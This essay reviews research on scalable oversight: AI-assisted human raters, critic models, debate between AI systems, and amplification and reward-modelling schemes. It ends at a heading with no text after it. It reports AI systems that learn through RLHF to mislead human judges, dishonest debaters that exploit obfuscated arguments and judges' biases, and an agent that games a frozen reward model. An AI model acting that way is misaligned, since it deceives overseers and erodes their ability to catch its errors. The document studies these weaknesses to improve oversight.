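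Raters shown only quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This resembles the nutrition experiment, in which people learned more from a reason alone than from a reason given with the answer. But the overall improvement could be due to chance. It was the only significant improvement among the nine forms of help (p = 0.023), and by a rough calculation, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong even if none of them worked.

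In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. With this bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. Every form of help also made raters slower.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used these raters' majority votes for the doubtful sentences, up from 89.3% with the unaided votes from the first wave. However, the assisted votes came later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain.

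### The raters improved and the help stopped working

A third wave supports that suspicion. Raters from the same pool, working without AI, were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The combined system was right about 90.3% when their majority votes decided the 280 doubtful sentences. Giving raters the quotations brought it to 90.5%, which is no real improvement.

Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their scores. On the doubtful sentences they scored 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for people working alone. In the second wave, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict without the confidence figure had also scored about 70%, but unaided raters had improved by seven points since then. It seems that people's own skill affects the result much less once they can see the verdict.

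The obvious explanation for the unaided raters' improvement is practice, since many had probably done the task before, and some had done similar fact-checking for other teams. They may also have learned from the AI, because nine of the ten groups in the second wave had seen some of its output.

The same rise could occur without any rater learning, if weaker raters dropped out. Suppose three quarters of raters score 80% and the rest score 60%, for an average of 75%. If the weaker ones leave, the average becomes 80%. Jain and colleagues describe the later raters as higher performing, and report averages for each wave rather than changes in individual raters' scores.

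Raters may also have tried harder in the third wave. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third, although three of the four groups in the third wave also had AI output to read.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The majority vote of unaided raters scored 85.8% in the third wave. For the first wave, the paper gives 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, so the improvement was either about five points or about one. The number of votes per sentence also differed between the waves.

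The second wave might help separate the effects of practice from those of exposure to AI, because the researchers had divided the pool into ten groups with different kinds of help. If people who had seen the quotations later did better alone than people who had worked unaided, they had probably learned something from the AI. The paper doesn't report this comparison, and some raters took part in further rounds that would make it harder to interpret. The averages show no sign of deskilling, but if weaker raters left, their departure could hide a loss of skill among those who stayed.

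### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested people on subjects they knew little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They wanted participants to succeed by evaluating the AI's answers rather than by relying on prior knowledge.

That concern came from their reanalysis of the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model did better than both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6, and 3.6 against 5.8 in a replication). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. But question difficulty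 could also explain the pattern, since hard questions would lead to both longer chats and more mistakes.

In their own first study, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions with two possible answers. The model, GPT-3.5, was right about exactly three of the four when asked directly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They guessed alone, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before they began, half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

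Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the model's own 75%. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model had been wrong. Per 100 questions, they therefore corrected about nine of the model's errors. To end up with 71 right, they must also have overruled about 13 of its correct answers, so overruling the model lowered accuracy overall.

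People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference overall. Those who had read the arguments did better when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. A bonus for useful questioning had no effect on accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had moved to the right answer during the chat, so the participant only had to agree. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by rephrasing their questions. The other 12 included slips, guesses and a person who already knew the answer. Questioning therefore exposed the model's mistake in only 40 of the 192 cases, about a fifth. A model that is consistently wrong, or that deceives people skilfully, would be harder to expose this way.

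The researchers also wanted to know whether the best judges had a technique that others could copy. They showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 did best, at 84.9%, when it imitated a participant whose conversations were unusually long. But Recchia and colleagues think the length mattered more than what the participant asked, because it gave the model more room to reason before answering.

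### Twenty minutes of research

The median time in that study, seven minutes per question, may be too short for hard legal and medical questions. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half the freelancers also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

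These suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 74% of the time. Among the roughly two thirds who had taken part in an earlier wave, the suggestions were associated with slightly worse results (72% against 74%). For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

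Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who looks them up may take each as support for the conclusion. Participants in the later wave showed the same tendency, although they earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

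The two best judges in the study had not seen GPT-4's answers. They were among ten other people who did the same research without AI. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The best two got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people with AI. Two scores that high among ten people would be very unlikely if everyone had been equally good at judging.

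Individual scores varied much less with AI (a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, instead of 12). People who follow the same answers tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Following them may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, as the verdicts in the fact-checking experiment seem to have done. But the ten were a small group recruited outside the randomised experiment, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

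People could have been much more accurate by combining their own research with GPT-4's answers. If a person's research is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, someone who always knew which to trust would score 93%. The participants scored about 74%.

It is still unclear what the top two did differently. After training on recordings of 72 of their research sessions, GPT-4o did no better on new questions than when asked directly. A good judge may rely on knowledge or persistence that a record of searches and web pages doesn't capture.

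### Critics that point out flaws

OpenAI's earlier *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested giving people criticism instead of answers. People looking for flaws in an answer could see the ones a model had found, and they reported more flaws in about the same time. Reports of minor flaws increased most, but reports of serious flaws also increased. People edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used. They also rated the answers lower, which is an improvement only if the criticism is sound.

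McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this on computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on possible mistakes. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know where the errors were. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. CriticGPT caught considerably more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

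Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already on the form. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, because reviewers often deleted its comments. Reviewers added their own comments less often, so they helped mostly by catching CriticGPT's false alarms, while CriticGPT found many of the problems in the code.

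A less controlled test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem with one of these answers, a second person who saw its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without criticism, second raters did so for only 6% of such answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. There was also no answer key, so some raters may have accepted wrong criticism.

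Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, and CriticGPT's test covered only short pieces of code. Automated criticism has since become routine, for example at the software company studied by He and colleagues. Jain and colleagues later tested a fact-checking assistant for raters on mistakes that a chatbot had actually made. The results suggest that critics might do better to show evidence and let the reviewer draw the conclusion, but this may not carry over from checking facts to reviewing code.

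### When training rewards approval

Raters can also get worse at detecting errors because the AI has changed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training that rewarded them for answers people were likely to approve. The training followed common practice, and nobody instructed the models to mislead. Without AI help, thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage of text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

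After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the share of correct answers hardly rose. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings from similar tasks | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
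| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters did not know which version they were judging, and they spent at least as much time on the later answers. They became easier to mislead because the wrong answers became more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, people accepted far fewer wrong answers, so the goal of the training seems to matter more than the training itself.

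The models were small by today's standards, and the time limits were tight, so judges with more time might catch more of the mistakes. The programming result depends on only ten people, but it shows that a score for error detection depends on both the person and the particular AI. The fact-checkers who improved from 75.1% to 82.7% were judging the same set of sentences from 2023 and 2024 each time, so their progress doesn't show that they could keep up with the mistakes of newer models.

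### Following wrong answers to simple puzzles

People also miss mistakes they could have found themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, when asked what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place, many people say first. Participants could consult an AI that sometimes gave a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

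The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted the AI's wrong answers 80% of the time. A less careful summary, gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, reports that people solved 31.5% of the puzzles when the AI was wrong and 45.8% when they had no AI. The 80% and the 31.5% can't cover the same answers, because people who follow wrong advice 80% of the time can be right at most 20% of the time. The 80% probably counts only cases where people consulted the AI.

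Shaw and Nave report that wrong AI answers lowered accuracy even when people had an incentive to be right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or did better on reasoning tests were less likely to. The experienced radiologists who resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners fit this pattern only loosely, since they presumably did better because they knew more about mammograms.

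A puzzle like the one about the runner takes a few seconds to check, so failing to check it reflects a lack of effort more than a lack of ability. An overseer could likewise fail to check the easy parts of a long piece of AI work. But the participants' task was to solve the puzzles, and people who are paid specifically to find an AI's mistakes may be more suspicious.

### What happened to the raters afterwards

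Most of these experiments measure some aspect of people's accuracy while an AI is assisting them, and several also measure error detection. They provide much less evidence about how well people judge without the AI's help.

| Study | Assisted accuracy | Error detection | Results without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Averages for each wave, with no follow-up of individuals |
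| Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 study | Yes | Yes | First guesses, before the help |
| Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 study | Yes | Yes | First impressions, and a separate group of ten |
| *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* | No | Number of flaws reported | Used for comparison with assisted work |
| McAleese and colleagues | No | Yes, as completeness of reviews | Used for comparison with assisted work |
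| Wen and colleagues | No | Yes, without help | All results |
| Shaw and Nave | Yes | Yes | Used for comparison with assisted answers |

No result in the last column comes from testing the same raters alone after a period of AI help. The third wave of fact-checking comes closest because its pool included people who had used the assistant before, but it mixes them with others.

The quotations were the most useful help, but they may not have taught raters much. They gave raters facts about one sentence at a time, and a rater could use them without getting better at finding such facts.

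### When a person adds anything

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, humans and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The analysis covers how people perform with the AI's help, not what they can do alone afterwards.

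The average covers very different cases. The combination usually beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. Combining the two also tended to reduce accuracy in decisions and improve results in creating content. Taken alone, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall gain or loss.

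Both later studies with a stronger AI partly fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 was right more often than the people questioning it, and their final score was lower than its own. The AI fact-checker was also better than its raters overall, but Jain and colleagues identified the sentences on which people were better and gave people only those, which made the combined score higher than either could reach alone.

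This method needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, and enough cases in which people are still better than the AI. Such cases may become rarer as AI improves. Identifying them also requires knowing the right answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as AI approaches the level of the experts who supply them.

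## Debates between AIs judged by people

When the AI fact-checker was wrong, only the one group that saw a simple debate was shown an argument for the other side. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the AI an opponent. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements for their own answer and against the other's. A person who knows less than either system reads the exchange and picks the winner.

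Debate is mainly a proposed way to train AI systems. A system is rewarded only for winning, which encourages it to point out flaws in its opponent's answer and to avoid claims its opponent could show to be false. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

Debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, even in front of a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

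### One line of argument

In one example, someone asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

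The judge didn't need to know anything about passports, and had to weigh only one objection at a time. A full comparison of the two places would cover many things, such as beaches, prices and weather, but each debater picks the point most likely to win, so the debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but two copies of the program can play on from it, and the novice can count the score at the end.

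They also give a mathematical example, simplified here with small numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her to split the total into primes up to 500 and primes above 500. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of Alice's counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. Alice then splits that half, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge has to check only Alice's additions and whether that one number is prime.

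In theory, debate makes a weak judge very powerful. Without debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can check an answer if it comes with evidence that is quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes.

### When nobody can find the mistake

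In a debate about primes, one debater, Bob, wins because he knows which half of the argument is wrong. By contrast, when people debated tricky physics questions in experiments at OpenAI in 2020, the dishonest side could make long arguments that both debaters knew were wrong but in which neither could find the faulty step. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem, known as obfuscated arguments. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the honest debater can then only guess where the mistake is.

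Theorists have since designed forms of debate meant to reduce the problem. Michael and colleagues suggest the simpler safeguard of letting judges say how sure they are, so that a confusing debate ends in an uncertain verdict. They saw little obfuscation in their own debates, but their debaters could support claims with quotations from a story, whereas the physics debaters had no such evidence.

Misleading arguments may also let a compelling lie win on some questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the examples of choosing a restaurant and choosing an immigration policy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) adds the objection that a debater on the wrong side may not be lying. If it sincerely believes the wrong answer, it may argue as well as its opponent, and the assumption about lies doesn't apply.

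### Stories the judge can't read

In earlier experiments with people as debaters, debates of one or two turns hadn't helped judges answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, and gave the debaters a bigger advantage over the judge. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

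For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, a setup the researchers call consultancy.

The 19 participants, most of them experienced in competitive debating, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

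When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 often repeated the same quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human advisers who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on similar stories. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The 21 judges in the debate and adviser tests may have been better than most, since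 the researchers had picked them from 30 people for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well.

Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. But accuracy rose to between 95% and 98% when Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on a debate and gave more weight to confident judges.

When a language model was the judge, more persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. Human judges, too, did worse with weaker debaters. This is encouraging if AI keeps getting more persuasive, because a skilled liar would face an equally skilled opponent. However, Khan and colleagues point out that their models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty. Both experiments used models from 2023, and a current model might lie much better.

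### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a topic that people have strong views about, unlike an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters or the single adviser, and could cite scientific sources.

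Judges went from 63.2% right before a debate to 70.1% after it. With a single adviser, they went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The improvements given in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, compare debate with the single adviser. Debate itself improved both groups by about 7 points. The first figure is larger because the adviser made mainstream judges worse, while sceptics improved with the adviser too. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics could be chance (p = 0.2).

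This is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears, because general scepticism had hardly affected how people judged specific claims. Before the debates, sceptics got 62% of the claims right and mainstream judges got 64% right.

Judges' confidence made more difference. Among those who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of the least confident but only 33.3% of the most confident. The single adviser corrected 41.9% of the most confident, which was not significantly different from debate. But among the least confident judges who started with the right answer, 40.7% abandoned it after hearing the adviser, compared with 11.8% after a debate.

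People seem bad at recognising a falsehood from the arguments alone when nobody is arguing against it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were unsure. Arguments for a falsehood were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth, which is little help to an overseer working on questions they can't answer.

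*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people in total. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from and relied only on the model's knowledge and skill.

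Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The 16-point rise overstates how well the judges did, because they started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. If many were guessing, their score would have moved back towards 50% even if they had learned nothing from the debate. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the nine-point difference in their final accuracy.

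### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Debate came out ahead in four of the five comparisons with human judges, usually by about ten points.

| Experiment | Debater or adviser | Right after a single adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
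| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

In all of these experiments, the researchers made the single adviser defend the wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case, and acknowledge that an ordinary assistant may be right more often. If an assistant chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, a judge who always accepted it would score higher than every figure in the table, but would catch none of its mistakes. Debate is most useful when there is a real chance that the AI is misleading people, as the researchers assumed here.

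In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the models chose which answer to defend, and the wrong answer convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy. But the judges were language models standing in for people.

Kenton and colleagues also found that debate beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but that the results were mixed when there was no hidden text. Hidden text makes debate look good because the judge knows almost nothing until the debaters start quoting. Khan and colleagues note that the quotations have to be verified, since otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

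It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from refuting lies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model judge was as accurate after one turn, before either side could reply, as after two. Seeing the evidence for both answers seemed to matter more than hearing the debaters attack each other. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of argument helped a deliberately weakened model judge, though not a normal one. People judging a far more capable AI may be more like the weakened judge.

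### Winning by style

A debater could also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters accuse different suspects in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or heavy emphasis on an early piece of information. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

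The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The study left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, as an opponent in a debate is meant to do. The study is good evidence that people are susceptible to such tricks, but it doesn't show how often the tricks would still work after a reply. It also used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six language models, so an average attempt would probably have less effect.

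### Do judges improve with practice?

Liu et al. and Carro et al. had each person judge a single debate. This prevented earlier debates from influencing the results, but it also meant that judges couldn't learn from one debate to the next. Rahman et al. had people judge several debates, but their main results average over all of them, so they don't show whether judges improved.

The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had the best conditions for learning, because they saw the right answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss the ones that had gone wrong. They developed three tactics for questioning a single adviser. One was to ask for quotations from random parts of the story, and another was to describe how the other answer could be true and ask for evidence against it. The third was to ask an AI adviser to summarise the whole story, because GPT-4's summary would often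 reveal that it was defending the wrong answer. The first two might work on any adviser, but the third depends on a weakness of one model.

The main results pool about seven months of sessions, so it is unknown whether these tactics made judges more accurate. The two best judges judged 36 debates in total and were right in all of them. If they judged 18 each, an average judge would have had about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right. With up to 19 judges, one or both perfect records could be due to luck.

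The mistakes give some idea of what practice could fix. The percentages in the paper imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates between people. In a third of these, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. A simple rule against stopping so early would prevent that. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which no amount of practice by the judge would correct. (Some debates had both problems.)

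Practice may also have affected the comparison between debate and consultancy. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, when judges were used to having two debaters. Some of the ten-point difference may come from their having less experience with a single adviser. But if judging debates had made them better judges in general, they would also have done better in the later consultancies, and the true difference would be larger than ten points.

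To limit learning, Khan and colleagues stopped giving judges the right answers after initial training. The closest thing to a learning curve is the judges' accuracy over successive batches of questions, which stayed between 86% and 92% in debates where they only read the transcript. This suggests that practice without feedback did little, but the researchers kept changing the questions, models and instructions, which could have hidden a small improvement.

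None of this shows how judges would do without the debaters. Such a test would be almost meaningless when the story is hidden from the judges, because they would have to guess however skilled they had become. The lasting benefit could be a better sense of when an expert is misleading them. The participants who moved from debates to consultancies could have shown this benefit, but there were no judges without debate experience to compare them with.

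Carro and colleagues also asked some judges, after a debate, a question about a different part of the same topic. Someone who had read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for instance, might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The paper describes this as a benefit that carries over, but the difference is far from significant (p = 1.0, presumably after a correction for multiple tests). The questions before and after were also different, so the second may have been easier. Even a clear gain would show that people had learned facts about the topic, not that they had become better judges.

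Debate might counter the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found in people who researched an AI's answers online. A debater with a reason to find contrary evidence could show them what they had overlooked, but this would help only while the debater was present.

### Choosing between chess advisers

In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong tried a version in which the judge has to act on the advice. In *Deception Chess*, a weaker player faces a stronger opponent with the help of three advisers who are better than both. One adviser is honest and two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. In the first game, the opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. In the second, a beginner played a weaker version of Komodo, rated 1400.

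Dishonest advisers sometimes found it hard to lie convincingly. One recalled suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately called terrible, and feeling unable to take it back. The other dishonest adviser presumably gained some trust by joining the criticism, a tactic that isn't possible in a debate with only two sides.

A few such games are very weak evidence of whether people can pick out honest advice. If advice gave players an even chance of winning, they would win both of two games a quarter of the time and lose both just as often. A player could also lose after trusting the right adviser, or win despite bad advice because the opponent blundered. Different people played each game, so the results can't show whether anyone improved either.

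The individual moves would be more informative, because if an engine graded every suggestion, researchers could measure directly how well the player detects errors. With enough games by the same person, they could also see whether that person was improving. The organiser later suggested using separate chess puzzles, which would produce many more decisions in the same time.

Chess is probably an easy case for debate, however. One participant in the discussion pointed out that with enough time, the advisers can play out the disputed line on the board. The player can then see the result, much like the novice in Irving and colleagues' Go example. People can seldom test advice about a new drug or a company's security so quickly.

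## What oversight schemes require of the human judge

Debate turns one hard question into a series of easier ones for a person to judge. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight in general as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Every scheme therefore works only if the person judges the easier problems well.

At a minimum, the designers of an oversight scheme assume that the person judges well with the AI's help. Researchers can check this weak assumption by measuring how accurate the person is with that help. The strong assumption is that the person's own judgement improves over years of such work, or at least doesn't get worse. A scheme that needs only the weak assumption at first can still fail later if it depends on a skill the person is gradually losing.

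### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI on tasks that nobody can do or judge alone. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport, where it would take about ten years to see which design worked better. The method avoids the wait:

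1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, for example about cost, passenger numbers and risks.
2. Copies of the AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train the AI to give that final answer directly.
5. The person starts again on harder questions with the improved AI.

At first the AI's answers are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts the AI can handle, and the process repeats. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training examples.

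The person and several copies of the AI have to do better together than one copy does alone. A small advantage is enough, but people don't always provide it. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned GPT-3.5 were right less often than the model alone, so training the model on their answers would probably have made it worse. (Those people weren't splitting questions, which might have worked better.)

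Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a fixed algorithm in place of the person. The AI learned all five, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. The training works when problems are split up perfectly, but the paper acknowledges that the experiments are no evidence that people can split up real problems.

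The algorithm also rejected some of the AI's answers. If the AI proposed a first stop that wasn't connected to the starting point, the algorithm recorded a question mark instead of a distance. A person comparing transport plans would have to notice when the AI had underestimated the cost of a tunnel, which is much harder. Amplification therefore requires people to catch the AI's errors as well as judge accurately with its help. It depends less directly on what they can do without help, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a very capable AI might eventually choose the smaller questions too.

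### Recursive reward modelling

In ordinary reward modelling, a person rates what an AI agent does, a program called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent is trained to earn high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed repeating this in stages. The first agent learns tasks that a person can rate alone. It then helps the person rate a second agent on harder tasks, the second helps with a third, and so on.

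Suppose we want to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading and rating every draft would take a person far too long, so earlier agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person rates the novel from these reports. If nobody thinks to ask whether the story is original, the ratings won't constrain the new agent's originality.

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, it can be very hard to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed route. They accept that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they expect evaluation to be easier again if the person also asks for an explanation. The fact-checking experiments give some reason to doubt this, since raters who saw an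 AI's reasoning and verdict missed more of its mistakes.

The person does a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up. The outcome can depend heavily on how many errors the person and the helper catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new agent inherits its helper's errors and adds another two percentage points. After ten stages, the error rate is 20%. If the person and the helper correct half of the inherited errors at each stage, the rate never exceeds 4%.

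The person also has to keep giving feedback after the reward model is trained. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, an agent trained against a frozen reward model learned to exploit it. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. The game score revealed the problem. A novel has no such score, so only the judge could notice.

### Debate and routing

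Recchia and colleagues point out that debate works only if true arguments have a systematic advantage with the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, makes this more precise by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater argues that a claim is true, and the opponent may overturn the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. The first debater can then win only with an argument that still holds if a few of the human's answers are wrong.

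Trained debaters influence which questions people have to answer. A judge who is right about 99% of a million ordinary questions is wrong about 10,000, and would always be wrong if a dishonest debater steered every debate towards those 10,000. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could provide better answers in some cases.

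*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) states more explicitly how little its scheme requires of the judge. In its main setting, the judge is weaker than both AI advisers and nearly always accepts an answer they agree on. If both advisers make the same mistake, the judge will almost certainly approve it.

Confidence-based routing works only while people are more accurate than the AI on its low-confidence cases. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a drop of about 11 percentage points in the raters' accuracy on those cases would have eliminated the gain.

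| Scheme | What the person does | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Splits questions and combines answers | Assisted accuracy above the AI's own, and error detection |
| Recursive reward modelling | Rates results with help from earlier agents | Assisted accuracy, and error detection at every stage |
| Debate | Decides which side is right | Assisted accuracy on the questions the debaters raise |
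| Confidence-based routing | Decides the doubtful cases | Unaided skill, or skill with evidence but no verdict |

Only routing needs unaided skill directly, but in the other three schemes the person sometimes has to recognise that the AI's help is wrong, which is hard without knowing the subject. The most experienced radiologists, for example, resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms better than inexperienced ones. The weak assumption may therefore hold only while people still have skills they learned without AI.

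### The calculator argument

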